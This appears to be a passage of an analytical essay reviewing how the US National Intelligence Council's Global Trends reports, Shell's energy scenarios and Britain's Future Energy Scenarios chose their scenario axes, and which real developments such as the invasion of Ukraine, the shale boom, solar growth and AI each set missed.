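Defense One counts a scenario involving a clash over Taiwan among the errors because no clash had occurred, which confuses a scenario with a forecast. The stronger complaint is that globalisation was "a force so ubiquitous" that the analysts generally wrote about it as irreversible, although they acknowledged that a pandemic could slow or stop it. Defense One published its comparison at the start of 2020, and within three months Covid-19 had closed borders around the world.

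### 2025: two axes and two empty corners

The fourth edition is the only one of these that comes close to naming its axes. In the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2025* (2008), the writers explain that they built the scenarios around two critical uncertainties. One was how much states would matter compared with other actors, such as religious movements and campaign groups. The other was the level of global cooperation. The table places each scenario according to the council's summary of it:

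| Scenario | Who drives events | Cooperation | Nearest real event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A World Without the West | States | Low, with rival groups of countries | The US left Afghanistan in 2021 |
| October Surprise | States | Too low to limit climate change | Hurricane Sandy closed the New York Stock Exchange in 2012 |
| BRICs' Bust-Up | States | Low, with China and India fighting over resources | Chinese and Indian soldiers clashed on their border in 2020 |
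| Politics Is Not Always Local | Campaigners, religious groups and businesses | High enough for a new climate agreement | The Paris Agreement of 2015, though governments negotiated it |

Three of the four scenarios are in the same corner of the grid, so on this reading the set covers only two corners, when four scenarios could have covered all four. The empty corners are a world where states cooperate well and a world where other actors dominate and nobody cooperates. The analysts came close to describing the second when they warned that criminal networks might take over and run several countries. The Islamic State, which governed millions of people from 2014, also fits there. The council had filled that corner in 2004 with its caliphate scenario but left it empty in 2008, when the new edition included a box on why al-Qaeda's wave of terrorism might be breaking up.

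A World Without the West was the most useful of the four. In it, an overburdened America withdraws from Afghanistan, Russia and China become partners out of convenience, hostility to China grows in the West, and trade barriers go up. All of that had happened by 2025. The scenario also has Europe refusing to take on more responsibility and NATO declining, whereas after 2022 European countries armed Ukraine, and Finland and Sweden joined NATO.

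None of the scenarios included the war. The analysts wrote that they could not rule out a return to the arms races and territorial expansion of the nineteenth century, but the war they described was between China and India. Their main uncertainties about Russia were whether it would become democratic and how the oil price would affect it. Russia had invaded Georgia three months before publication, so a careful planner had good reason to add its ambitions to the list. The report gives a pandemic as an example of a possible shock and discusses it in a separate box, but no scenario is built around one.

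Technology was not an axis either. Global Trends 2025, published in 2008, treated it mainly as a possible solution to shortages of energy, food and water. Its review of the twentieth century argued that geopolitical rivalry had caused more sudden breaks than technology had, while conceding that its writers had often underestimated technology. By 2025 companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on artificial intelligence, and Washington was restricting China's access to the chips it runs on. The Air Force's planners had made the speed of technical progress an axis in 1996, and a similar axis in the 2008 report would have left room for AI, even though nobody then could have been expected to describe a chatbot.

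The range of futures was too narrow even on energy. The analysts expected that few countries would still be able to increase oil production substantially, but American output then more than doubled because of shale drilling.

### What Horowitz and Tetlock wanted instead

In 2012 Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock reviewed the council's record since 1997 in an article for *Foreign Policy*. Tetlock had spent 20 years collecting some 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), which carries an extract from the article in The Monkey Cage, says that most experts looking five years ahead do only marginally better than "dart-throwing chimps", and that looking 15 to 20 years ahead is harder still. Horowitz told The Washington Times that the most common fault in such reports was basing their view of the distant future on present conventional wisdom.

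Their remedy, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), was to attach explicit and testable probabilities to possible futures. If the council had done this for its eight discontinuities in 2000, it might have noticed that at least one was likely to happen, even if each was unlikely. If each had a 15% chance of happening by 2015 and none affected the others, the chance of at least one would be about 73% (1 − 0.85⁸). The real shocks were connected, which would change the figure, but the example shows why it was a mistake in 1997 to leave surprises out on the grounds that each one is rare.

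Adding probabilities would not have fixed the omissions, because an analyst can estimate the chance of a future only after someone has listed it. Tetlock's own findings also complicate the complaint about straight-line projections, since his experts were less accurate than simple extrapolation. Extrapolation may well give the best single guess, but it is a poor basis for a set of scenarios, which should include futures where that guess is wrong.

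The council's defenders reply that the reports were never forecasts. Pavgi's *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015* quotes David Gordon, a main author of the 2015 edition, who called it a set of "explorations" of likely and potential changes. The council likewise described the 2025 edition as an account of the factors likely to shape events. This is a fair defence of the scenarios, but not of the many flat statements about what "will" happen or the list of "relative certainties" at the front of the 2025 edition. Gordon also told Pavgi that the fundamental thing his team got right was the rise of China, so critics may also point to what it got wrong.

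Horowitz and Tetlock wanted the council to continue this work. In a passage quoted by Giddy Minds (2012), they argue that it connects intelligence officers with outsiders and makes policymakers step back from daily business, even if it barely improves anyone's knowledge of the future. Their main proposal made slow progress, and Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues still found the government's forecasting underdeveloped in *Geopolitical Forecasting: How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (2021). *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Political Science Quarterly, 2022) covers James Wirtz and Roger George's assessment of the 2025 edition, in which they found several analytical biases. They also observe that scholars and practitioners have spent relatively little time asking why some important developments are missed entirely.

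### Did the analysts hold American conduct fixed?

One possible reason is that the analysts varied everyone's behaviour except their own government's. The Nation's *The US Intelligence Community's New Year Wish* makes a blunt version of this criticism, arguing that people hired to protect the status quo will be bad at imagining alternatives to it.

The reports did consider futures in which the United States loses influence. In the Post-Polar World, it pulls its troops out of Europe and begins to leave Korea and Japan. In A World Without the West, it gives up on Central Asia. In 2000, when the country had no serious rival, the council also told an incoming president that American influence wanes in all four of its scenarios.

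*Global Trends 2015* and *Global Trends 2025* each list eight key uncertainties, and neither list includes American conduct. The first covers the policies of China, Russia, Japan and India, but mentions the United States mainly as an economy that might slow down or a target for attack. The second includes whether China and Russia will become more democratic. *Global Trends 2025* treats it as relatively certain that the United States will remain the most powerful country but become less dominant. Although the main text of *Global Trends 2015* gives the role of the United States as the seventh driver, it has no row in the table that shows how the drivers behave in each scenario.

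In these scenarios, American policy changes in response to other developments. In the Post-Polar World, the country turns inward because its economy stagnates, Latin America is in crisis and Asia seems calm. In A World Without the West, it withdraws because it feels overburdened. None of these scenarios has a prosperous United States choosing to turn against its alliances and the trading system it built. Trump took office in 2017 with unemployment below 5%, and the next year he put tariffs on steel from America's allies. The council had treated American commitment and American strength as a single factor, the same mistake the Air Force's planners had made in 1996.

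The analysts could have separated the two. Pat Buchanan had campaigned for the Republican nomination on an "America First" platform in 1992 and won the New Hampshire primary in 1996, a few months before the first Global Trends conferences.

Wars started by the United States are also missing. The 1997 analysts correctly predicted that Saddam Hussein would be gone by 2010, but they did not suggest that an American invasion would remove him. Gordon told Pavgi that the world changes once something very big happens, and Pavgi gives the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan as the example. But the invasion of Iraq was hardly an outside event, since an American president ordered it and the report was written to inform American presidents.

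The gap has a respectable explanation. According to the strategist Thomas Barnett, cited by Silberzahn & Jones, the intelligence community believes it must analyse and never advocate a policy. A president would have cause to object if intelligence agencies began recommending policies, or predicting that the next president would seriously damage NATO. The council also considered American policy its readers' decision. In 2008 it told readers who disliked where events were heading to develop policies that would change their course. The climate panel's governments had used similar reasoning when they asked for scenarios without new climate policy.

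But the reasoning suits a report about the next four years better than one about the next fifteen. A president who took office in January 2001 had to leave office by January 2009, and would have no more control over American policy after that than over Beijing's. The council could have described a few American policies and their consequences without recommending any, as it had briefly done in the Post-Polar World. It moved in that direction in 2012, when it made the role of the United States one of its main uncertainties.

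### Evidence of influence on decisions

There is no good evidence that any of these four editions changed a decision. In 2008 the council reported only "anecdotal evidence" that the work had influenced participants from outside the government, and said that ideas from it had appeared in many other intelligence reports. The council had an interest in showing that its work was influential, and neither claim is about what the government did.

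The *Quadrennial Intelligence Community Review (QICR) 2009*, a planning document from the following year, is stronger evidence that planners used the scenarios. It drew heavily on *Global Trends 2025* for scenarios to examine which missions the intelligence agencies might face by 2025 and which capabilities they would need. The results were meant to help shape the next National Intelligence Strategy, so this work could affect budgets and recruitment, although that does not show that any choice would have been different with other scenarios. If planners kept close to the council's four scenarios, they would have considered a war between China and India over energy but not a Russian invasion of a neighbour.

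## Global Trends after 2012 and the end of the series

The National Intelligence Council had heard several of these criticisms by 2012. Before starting a fifth edition, it commissioned academics to review the first four, and *Global Trends 2030* (2012) opens with their findings. The reviewers thought the council had taken America's central role for granted, underestimated how fast the world was changing and said too little about crises. Readers abroad had complained that the earlier editions barely discussed how the United States would affect other countries. Between 2012 and 2021 the council tried three new ways of choosing what to vary in its scenarios.

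### American policy becomes an uncertainty

The 2030 edition began with four "megatrends" that the council considered virtually certain. Individuals would become richer and better educated, power would spread to more countries and networks, populations would age and move to cities, and demand for food, water and energy would rise. The council then listed six "game-changers", phrased as questions. Would the world economy collapse or prove resilient? Would governments keep up with change? Would conflict increase? Would instability in the Middle East and South Asia spread? Would new technology come in time to raise productivity and ease the strains of a growing population? Could the United States reinvent the international system with new partners?

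Two answers to each question give 64 combinations, and the council wrote four scenarios. In "Stalled Engines", its most plausible worst case, America and Europe turn inward and the risk of war in Asia rises. In "Fusion", its most plausible best case, China, Europe and the United States jointly halt a conflict in South Asia and then cooperate widely. "Gini Out-of-the-Bottle", named after a measure of inequality, describes a world of clear winners and losers. In "Nonstate World", companies, charities and big cities take the lead on global problems.

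The world economy grows fastest in Fusion, followed by Nonstate World, Gini and Stalled Engines. Cooperation declines in roughly the same order, so the council had tied prosperity to cooperation.

In the Gini scenario, the United States gains energy independence and remains the strongest power but no longer acts as the world's policeman. Earlier editions had mostly shown America withdrawing because it was weak or overburdened. A critic in Time objected that an economically confident United States tends to be more engaged in the world. By 2025, however, the country was the world's largest oil producer and its president was raising tariffs on allies, so the council was right to keep the combination of strength and withdrawal.

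Global Trends 2030 was less bold about a complete American withdrawal, which it put in a box of eight "Black Swans". The box also included a new respiratory disease that could kill people worldwide within six months. Putting these events in a box repeated the weakness of the 2000 report's box of discontinuities.

The new American axis also lacked clear poles. In the Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030*, the defence researcher David Adesnik pointed out that the council had announced the end of American dominance without defining dominance. The council expected the United States to remain "first among equals", which sounded to him like the status quo.

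### One line with three positions

The National Intelligence Council published its next edition, *The Paradox of Progress*, in January 2017. The report looked ahead to about 2035, but the council left the year out of the title because a date conveyed "a false precision". The team consulted more than 2,500 people and began by listing the assumptions behind American foreign policy. Gregory Treverton, the council's chair, called the list "stunningly long". He singled out the "prosperity presumption", the belief that richer people will also be happier, more democratic and less inclined to go to war.

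The council named three main uncertainties: how governments and citizens would renegotiate what they expected of each other, how the major powers would compete and cooperate, and how far anyone would prepare for long-term problems such as climate change. Crossing these would have given at least eight combinations. Instead the council sorted its scenarios by the level at which people respond to disorder, which amounts to a single axis with three positions. In "Islands" each country looks after itself, in "Orbits" major powers build regional spheres of influence, and in "Communities" local governments, companies and cross-border groups take over work that national governments can no longer do.

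In Islands, an economist looks back on the 20 years after the financial crisis of 2008. Governments have turned to protectionism, the American alliance system is withering, and a "global pandemic of 2023" has cut travel and slowed trade. The real pandemic came three years earlier. This time the National Intelligence Council had included a pandemic in a scenario, but as the last of nine reasons for slow growth. An official could have used Islands to think about closed borders, but hardly about hospitals or vaccines. The council later admitted in *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* that it had imagined pandemics without grasping how disruptive one could be.

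In The Hill's *National Intelligence Council report presents many questions, few answers*, Shay Hershkovitz, a former Israeli intelligence officer, found little in the 2017 edition that sociologists had not written in the 1990s. He also thought the council mistook Western habits of thought for rationality in general, and that this would lead to unpleasant surprises from countries such as Iran. He objected that the report treated the United States as one actor among many and practically ignored Donald Trump, who was about to become president. He was most troubled by its lack of concrete recommendations.

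The timetable helps to explain Trump's absence. According to World Politics Review's *How to Read the National Intelligence Council's Latest Global Trends Report*, the council finishes its work before anyone knows who has won the election. Hershkovitz was also too harsh about the scenarios, which include an America that puts domestic problems first, one that defends its interests abroad and one that works with cities and companies. But an incoming president needs to compare withdrawal with engagement in the same world, and the scenarios don't allow this because each policy seems to belong to a different one.

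### Three questions and five worlds

The last published edition, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*, came out in March 2021. The National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for 2040* sets out the questions behind its five stories. How severe are the coming global challenges? How do states and other actors engage with the world? What do states prioritise? The council answered the first question for each scenario itself, and the other answers here come from the stories:

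| Scenario | Global challenges | Engagement | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | Worsen gradually | Democracies cooperate under American leadership | Innovation and public services |
| A World Adrift | Worsen gradually | Major powers ignore the rules, and China dominates Asia | Short-term relief at home |
| Competitive Coexistence | Worsen gradually | The US and China trade heavily but compete for influence | Economic growth |
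| Separate Silos | Severe | Countries retreat into rival blocs | Security and self-sufficiency |
| Tragedy and Mobilization | Severe | The EU, China and campaign groups lead a global coalition | Food, health and the environment |

Stating the questions was an improvement because it let readers see how the council had arrived at its scenarios. The council also responded to the reviewers' complaint about crises by basing two scenarios on severe shocks.

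However, the table shows a new bundled axis. The rivalry between the United States and China dominates the three worlds in which challenges worsen gradually. It matters less in the two severe worlds, because both countries have bigger problems. The council therefore wrote no scenario in which a global disaster makes the rivalry worse, although Covid-19 had just done so. In 2020 the two governments blamed each other for the pandemic, and each closed one of the other's consulates.

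American conduct, a game-changer in 2012, also became less prominent in 2021, when it was only part of a general question about what states would do. In A World Adrift, Japan and South Korea doubt that America will protect them, while the United States tries to keep its remaining allies in the region. None of the five scenarios shows a strong United States choosing to push its allies away. The scenarios still lacked the probabilities that Horowitz and Tetlock had asked for.

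### Artificial intelligence as a trend

None of these three editions used AI as an axis. The summary of the 2030 edition mentions robotics, automation and big data but not AI. Its question about technology was whether breakthroughs would come in time to help, so the bad outcome was too little progress. It treated the spread of dangerous technology as one of the near-certainties.

By 2017 AI featured in a scenario called Islands, in which it disrupts more industries than economists expected and displaced workers force some governments to leave trade agreements. Later, people working alongside machines begin to reverse the job losses. But the council treated government preparation for new technology as the relevant uncertainty, and did not vary how powerful the technology became.

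The 2040 edition covers AI in much more detail. It predicts that AI will affect almost every part of life, transform most industries and give armies that adopt it a strong advantage, while raising the risk of accidental escalation. It cites an estimate that AI could add 1.2% a year to the world economy if 70% of companies adopted some form of it by 2030. It lists "runaway AI" among threats to life on a global scale, alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war. A timeline also includes artificial general intelligence, a future system that might match or exceed human understanding and learning, but notes that its "emergence and capability are unclear".

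A development that might threaten life worldwide, and whose arrival is unclear, is about as critical an uncertainty as there could be. The National Intelligence Council missed it as an axis because it classed technology as a "structural force", along with population, the environment and economics. The council explains in the foreword that it chose these subjects partly because it could project them "with a reasonable degree of confidence", but the technology chapter warns that "timelines remain uncertain". The council's *Executive Summary* describes the structural forces as setting the bounds of the future world, which left the actors in each scenario to respond to them. Yet Axios' *The global future is looking dark and stormy* (2021) said that technology, including AI, would largely determine which of the five futures arrived.

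Mathew Burrows, the main author of three earlier editions, noticed the gap within weeks. In *Reading between the lines of the US intelligence community's latest reports*, Burrows (2021) praised the council for being blunt about the challenges facing the United States, but he thought the scenarios worked through the possible relations between China and the West "in an almost mechanical way". He also asked why none of them considered whether AI would empower or disempower humans. Burrows was reviewing his successors and may have been a little hard on them, but he wrote this in April 2021, a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT, so the omission was visible without hindsight.

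### The 2040 scenarios in December 2026

It is too early to score these scenarios because many of their decisive events, such as the famine in Tragedy and Mobilization, are set in the 2030s. Only their starting conditions and general direction can be compared with what has happened so far.

Parts of A World Adrift already look familiar, such as high public debt, "wild policy swings", major powers that ignore international rules and a Russia aligned with China. In Separate Silos, governments put up trade barriers by the early 2030s and split economies that many economists had thought inseparable, but America's tariffs came sooner, in 2025. Competitive Coexistence correctly includes a long trade war in the 2020s, but nobody can yet test its revival of trade in the 2030s.

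The clearest omission from Global Trends 2040 is Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began 11 months after publication. In Renaissance of Democracies, Russia threatens to intervene in neighbouring countries, and in Competitive Coexistence, post-Putin Russia supports the economic policies of the rich democracies. Russia had taken Crimea in 2014, so the council could reasonably have included a large war.

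The scenarios match actual events least well on technology. In A World Adrift, technology fails to solve the world's problems. In Separate Silos, innovation declines because countries cannot attract talent or collaborate, although AI helps some of them adapt. The big technological boom comes in Renaissance of Democracies, where it revives growth, public trust and cooperation. This is close to the prosperity presumption that Treverton warned about. In December 2026, AI is advancing very fast in a world that otherwise has more in common with A World Adrift or Separate Silos, and none of the five scenarios has that combination.

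The scenarios now seem to be missing an axis for how capable AI will become, and how soon. Whether people stay in control of it would be a separate axis, since a very capable system might or might not obey them.

### The edition that never appeared

The next edition was due in 2025, and a draft was complete. The council is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which Tulsi Gabbard then led under President Trump. On 20 August, ODNI (2025) announced that she would shrink the office by more than 40%. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* says she was eliminating the Strategic Futures Group, the team that wrote Global Trends.

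The official reason was political bias. According to the fact sheet, members of a "deep state" had used the group to push a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft and found that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". The fact sheet cites no passage from the draft. It lists expected savings for several other bodies but not for this group, so money does not seem to have been the main motive.

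Critics believe the findings were unwelcome. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, citing The New York Times, says former officials pointed to the material on climate change, which conflicted with the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the reports had ever pursued a political agenda. In The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence officer, argued that the reports were more detached from current policy debates than almost anything else the agencies produce.

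Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the draft. If the draft did promote policies, it broke the council's rule against doing so. But the 2040 edition makes the charge of partisanship harder to believe, because the council prepared it largely during Trump's first term and still built a scenario on environmental catastrophe. The official wording also refers to a conflict with the president's priorities. That conflict is no evidence of poor analysis, because scenarios should show presidents futures that conflict with their priorities.

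The series had faced political pressure before. Burrows recalls that "multipolarity" and America's relative decline were taboo subjects until his team "snuck them into" the 2008 edition. In the previous edition, the writers had moved terrorism to the back and opened with China and India, although the Bush administration cared far more about terrorism. He regrets that his warnings about China went unheeded for a decade or more, so even the futures that were published despite the taboos did not necessarily influence anyone.

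In 2025 the sponsor rejected the whole set. Straight Arrow News notes that to revive the series, a future president would first have to install a new team and compile a great deal of data. The Center for Climate & Security (2026), which campaigns on the security risks of climate change, argues that cutting such work leaves the government with a blind spot on climate, public health and AI. The cancelled edition would have been the first since ChatGPT's release, and the public does not know whether it used AI as an axis.

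## Energy scenarios at Shell and at Britain's grid operator, 1990 to 2026

Energy scenarios are easier to check than intelligence reports, because oil output, solar panels and power stations can be counted afterwards, and they are revised more often. Shell has released public versions of its global scenarios since 1992, according to Wilkinson and Kupers, and the operator of Britain's electricity grid has produced scenarios every year since 2011. Both have changed their axes several times, so readers can see which futures appeared or disappeared with each change.

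### Shell stops asking whether markets will win

Shell's 1992 scenarios treated the spread of free markets as an open question. In "New Frontiers" countries opened their economies, while in "Barricades" people resisted because they feared for their jobs and their way of life. By 1995 the planners considered the question closed. They called their new premise TINA, "there is no alternative", meaning that no country could escape globalisation, liberalisation and new technology. The main public sets since then have varied and fixed the following:

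| Year | Scenarios | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Just Do It!, Da Wo | Whether individualists or close-knit societies do best | Markets keep opening |
| 2005 | Low Trust Globalisation, Open Doors, Flags | Which two of efficiency, social cohesion and security a society achieves | It must sacrifice the third |
| 2008 | Scramble, Blueprints | Whether governments act late or early on energy and climate | Demand surges and supply struggles to keep up |
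| 2013 | Mountains, Oceans | Whether governments or markets shape the energy system | Cities and energy demand grow |
| 2018 | Sky, added to the 2013 pair | Whether the world pursues the Paris climate goal | In Sky, it succeeds |
| 2021 | Waves, Islands, Sky 1.5 | Whether wealth, security or health comes first | The world eventually cuts its emissions |
| 2025 and 2026 | Archipelagos, Surge, Horizon | How much AI raises growth, and how far security worries divide countries | Net zero comes sooner or later |

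Da Wo, Chinese for "Big Me", described societies that prosper through trust and helpful government, which favoured Asia. The Asian financial crisis began two years later, and many economists partly blamed the close ties between the region's governments, banks and companies. The more serious omission was Barricades, a scenario of revolt against open markets that Shell's planners had imagined and then discarded. The 1995 scenarios ran to 2020, a period that included the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's first election.

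Some of the doubt returned in 2001 with a scenario called "Prism", in which culture and history pulled regions in different directions. After the attacks of September 2001 and the collapse of the energy company Enron, the planners drew a triangle with market efficiency, social cohesion and security at its corners, and assumed that a society could have any two of the three. The scenario Low Trust Globalisation combined efficiency and security, with intrusive checks on everyone. Open Doors combined efficiency and cohesion, and Flags combined security and cohesion in a nationalistic world.

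If each goal is an axis with two poles, achieved or not, these three scenarios have a pair coverage of 75%, or 9 pairs out of 12. The missing pairs are those where two goals fail together. This happened in 2008, when the financial system and public trust both broke down, and in 2022, when much of Europe lost both cheap gas and secure gas. The triangle was a good way to make managers think about trade-offs, but it relied on the assumption that a society that gave something up would get something in return.

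### Three hard truths and the shale boom

Shell's 2008 scenarios started from three "hard truths": energy demand was surging, supply would struggle to keep up, and climate change was a pressing reality. In Scramble, governments compete for fuel, burn more coal and neglect the climate until floods and storms force them to act. In Blueprints, coalitions of cities, companies and countries adopt rules earlier. Millett (2011), in *Thinking long-term*, describes the two as the ends of a spectrum, with the real future assumed to lie somewhere between them. Shell's chief executive, Jeroen van der Veer, publicly preferred Blueprints, although some of the scenario team thought the company should stay neutral.

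The actual future fell outside the range of the scenarios because the shale boom raised American oil production from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 13 million in 2025. The planners had ruled out plentiful oil and gas by treating tight supply as a given instead of an axis. Napier Collyns, a veteran of the scenario team, admitted in a film for Shell that even the most interesting scenarios of ten or fifteen years earlier had not considered such developments. Yet drillers in Texas were already producing large quantities of shale gas by 2008, so a careful planner could have varied supply.

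The omission may have mattered to Shell's investments. The company spent about $7 billion looking for oil off Alaska and gave up in 2015, after a disappointing well and a collapse in the oil price. A scenario with plentiful oil would have been an obvious test of that project. Shell also writes scenarios that it does not publish, so it may have run such a test privately.

Shell's 2008 scenarios anticipated neither that year's record oil prices nor the recession that followed, but the missing axis did less harm because the planners could add it quickly. They had already used a computer model of the world energy system to trace the effects of a deep recession. Within days of the collapse of Lehman Brothers, they presented recession scenarios to Shell's executive committee. Millett reports that this private work influenced business decisions in 2009 and 2010.

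The same model had a drawback, which Wilkinson and Kupers call "model lock-in". Its basic assumptions were hard to change, and neither the shale gas boom nor Germany's decision to speed up its shift to renewables fitted them. A modelling assumption can therefore exclude a future from every scenario, even when the scenarios' stories differ widely.

Shell's 2013 scenarios, Mountains and Oceans, linked climate outcomes to how people are governed. In Mountains, governments play a strong role and promote natural gas and carbon capture, which moderates emissions. In Oceans, political power is more widely distributed, markets shape the energy system, and the climate changes dramatically. Neither scenario included markets cutting emissions quickly. By 2025 solar panels and batteries were cheap enough to spread under governments of every kind, while carbon capture handled far less than 1% of the world's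 emissions.

Shell had a more useful scenario for the gas shock of 2022. In Islands, published a year before Russia invaded Ukraine, governments put national security first and the international order frays. The scenario gave managers a reason to ask what might happen to Shell's Russian assets, though it did not predict that Russia would cut off Europe's gas. Shell still owned more than a quarter of the Sakhalin-2 gas project when the invasion began, and withdrawing from Russia cost it about $4 billion. Different axes would probably not have prevented this loss, because Shell's scenarios already included the relevant kind of future.

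### Climate goals and artificial intelligence

Since 2018 Shell has included a scenario that starts with a climate goal and works backwards. Such a scenario shows how fast the world would have to change, but it is a poor test of an oil company's plans because in it the world always reaches the goal. Shell (2025) separates its latest version, Horizon, from two scenarios that explore current trends.

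AI became important in the 2025 set. It appears in all three scenarios, but starts a new wave of economic growth only in Surge. According to Wood's slide presentation for Shell, *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025), governments in Surge put the economic benefits ahead of worries about hardware and data because those benefits meet more immediate needs. In Archipelagos, worries about resources, borders and trade hold technology back (Shell, *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios*, 2025).

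This combines fast AI progress with relaxed governments. It leaves out a world in which AI advances quickly because rival countries are afraid of falling behind. Global Trends 2040 left out a similar world, and the world of December 2026 is close to it. Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) nevertheless keeps the same three scenarios.

Every scenario in the latest set also assumes that net carbon dioxide emissions eventually end. Shell (2026) says the question is no longer whether society can reach net zero but "how soon". The Surge scenario could plausibly limit warming to 2°C, while Archipelagos serves as a warning. Shell's set has no obvious counterpart to the climate researchers' High scenario, in which countries roll back their policies.

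Evidence that any of these scenario sets changed Shell's investments comes mostly from Shell. The company says the 2005 scenarios reinforced the importance of natural gas in its business, and that later ones made biofuels look attractive before it began producing ethanol in Brazil in 2011. But it also describes scenarios as only one of many inputs to strategy. Wilkinson and Kupers think the global scenarios helped decisions "only indirectly".

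### One gigawatt of solar power, or thirteen

Britain's *Future Energy Scenarios* are more closely connected to spending. National Grid, which then ran the transmission network, started them in 2011. National Grid ESO, a separate company within the group, later took them over, and the National Energy System Operator (NESO) took over from it in 2024.

In 2011 the planners expected Britain to have about 1 gigawatt (GW) of solar capacity by 2020. It passed that level by 2012. By 2020 it had more than 13 GW, as National Grid ESO acknowledged in a review of the first ten years.

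The choice of axes did not cause this error, because the first editions did not arrange their scenarios on axes. The review gives a single figure for the three 2011 scenarios, which suggests that they shared much the same low assumption about solar power. The cost of solar fell by about half between 2010 and 2012. The government had introduced generous payments for small solar installations in 2010, before the planners published their first scenarios, so the planners had good reason to try a much higher figure.

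They then made the mistake harder to correct. The "Accelerated Growth" scenario showed solar capacity rising faster in 2012 than it had in 2011, but National Grid dropped it in 2013 after consulting outsiders. The review concedes that a scenario of high growth and innovation might have revealed solar's potential sooner. In National Grid's *UK Future Energy Scenarios Stakeholder Feedback* (2014), one participant mentions the loss of Accelerated Growth but suggests replacing it with a very slow scenario because people had become more pessimistic.

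The scenarios did better on other technologies, such as electric vehicles. Britain had just over 400,000 of them at the end of 2020, within the range of every edition since 2012. But the planners were slow to recognise how fast coal would decline. National Grid ESO chose these cases itself, so they are not a complete measure of its record, although it included two failures.

### The British axes change

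National Grid drew its first grid in 2014, and the operator has changed the axes several times since:

| Editions | What varied | Scenarios | How many met the 2050 climate target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Sustainability and affordability | 4 | 2 |
| 2015 to 2017 | Green ambition and prosperity | 4 | 1 |
| 2018 and 2019 | Speed of decarbonisation and decentralisation | 4 | 2 met the old target of an 80% cut, none met net zero |
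| 2020 to 2023 | Speed of decarbonisation and societal change | 4 | 3 |
| 2024 and 2025 | Fuel mix and consumer engagement | 3 pathways and a counterfactual | 3 |

In 2014 National Grid expanded its set of two scenarios, which participants had found too narrow, to a grid of four. Participants wanted it to use the energy "trilemma" of sustainability, affordability and security of supply. National Grid varied the first two and kept supply secure in every scenario. It added "No Progression" and "Low Carbon Life" to the existing "Gone Green" and "Slow Progression". In "Low Carbon Life", a growing economy and rapid innovation bring local renewable power.

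Participants found the axes unclear, so in January 2015 National Grid renamed them "prosperity", which its *Future Energy Scenarios Stakeholder Feedback* (2015) defines as the money available for investment, and "green ambition", the importance politicians attach to environmental policy. Readers had also complained that Low Carbon Life was confusing and inconsistent, and National Grid replaced it with "Consumer Power", a richer world with less interest in the environment. Low Carbon Life had much in common with the solar boom then under way.

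Some participants asked for scenarios in which supply was less reliable. National Grid refused because it wanted the scenarios to identify investments in the network, and it thought those that missed the reliability standard would be of little use. The standard allowed an expected three hours a year in which supply might fall short. Designing a network to meet a standard makes sense, but planners also need to know what could make the network fail. The gas shock of 2022 was a different kind of problem for Britain, since supplies continued but prices soared, and keeping supply secure in every scenario did not protect customers from higher bills.

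### Falling costs, then a new law

In July 2018 National Grid changed its axes to the speed of decarbonisation and the level of decentralisation. Renewable energy had become much cheaper, and National Grid's *Changes from FES 2017 to FES 2018* (2018) says the new axes would break the causal link between prosperity and decarbonisation. In the old set of scenarios, only the one in the rich and green quadrant met the 2050 target. In the new set, two scenarios met it, one based on large power stations and networks and the other on local energy.

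National Grid broke the link by combining green ambition and prosperity in a new speed axis, so the scenarios no longer varied them separately. The old axes allowed for a poor country that decarbonises quickly because solar power is cheap, but the story written for that quadrant assumed there was too little money to do so. Rewriting the story would have fixed the problem while keeping the two axes separate.

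The next change followed a change in the law. In May 2019 the government committed itself to net zero emissions by 2050, but none of the four main scenarios published that July reached net zero. Early consultation had found no broad support for including one that did. The possibility was already known, since the government had asked its climate advisers about a net zero target in October 2018.

That same month, 80% of respondents to a consultation had agreed to keep the existing framework, according to NESO's *Future Energy Scenarios* (2018). In February 2020 the operator reported clear agreement on the need to change it. NESO's *2020 Stakeholder Feedback Document* (2020) explains that decentralisation was no longer the most useful uncertainty to vary. Thirty-four respondents had rated nine possible axes. Speed of decarbonisation rated well and degree of electrification was the next most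 popular, but workshop participants found electrification too specific. The operator instead chose societal change, meaning how much people would have to alter their homes and habits.

Energy companies and network owners made up 100 of the 120 participants who gave significant advice on the framework, and consumers and their representatives made up only 6. The chosen axis combined several questions about consumers into one. At one end, homes have electric heating and good insulation, and people shift their electricity use to help the grid. At the other end, there is more hydrogen, less insulation and less willingness to shift. Winter would be hard for the grid if homes had electric heating but were draughty, and people ignored requests to use less at peak times. The axis made planners less likely to consider that combination, even though networks have to be big enough for peak demand.

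Three of the four scenarios in the 2020 edition reached net zero, one of them in 2048. The fourth cut emissions by 68% from their 1990 level, according to Current News' *FES 2020 digitalisation open data identified as critical* (2020). A later version of the slowest scenario, "Falling Short", almost met the old target of an 80% cut, according to NESO's *Groundbreaking innovation projects set to bolster energy*. Only one of the four scenarios in 2017 had met that target, so the slowest scenario was now close to the fastest one from 2017.

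### From what could happen to what should

The 2024 edition replaced scenarios with "pathways", which all reach net zero in 2050 at the same pace. They differ in their use of hydrogen and electricity and in how far consumers help to balance the grid. NESO's *Future Energy Scenarios* (2024) says the framework now identifies what should happen instead of exploring what could happen. The operator wanted to plan the network strategically instead of reacting to events. A world that misses the target remains as a "counterfactual", outside the main set.

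There is a good case for planning only around pathways that reach net zero. Britain is legally required to reach it, and transmission lines take many years to build, so a planner who waits to see which scenario comes true may leave wind farms without a connection. But a plan tested only against those pathways may not work if Britain misses the target.

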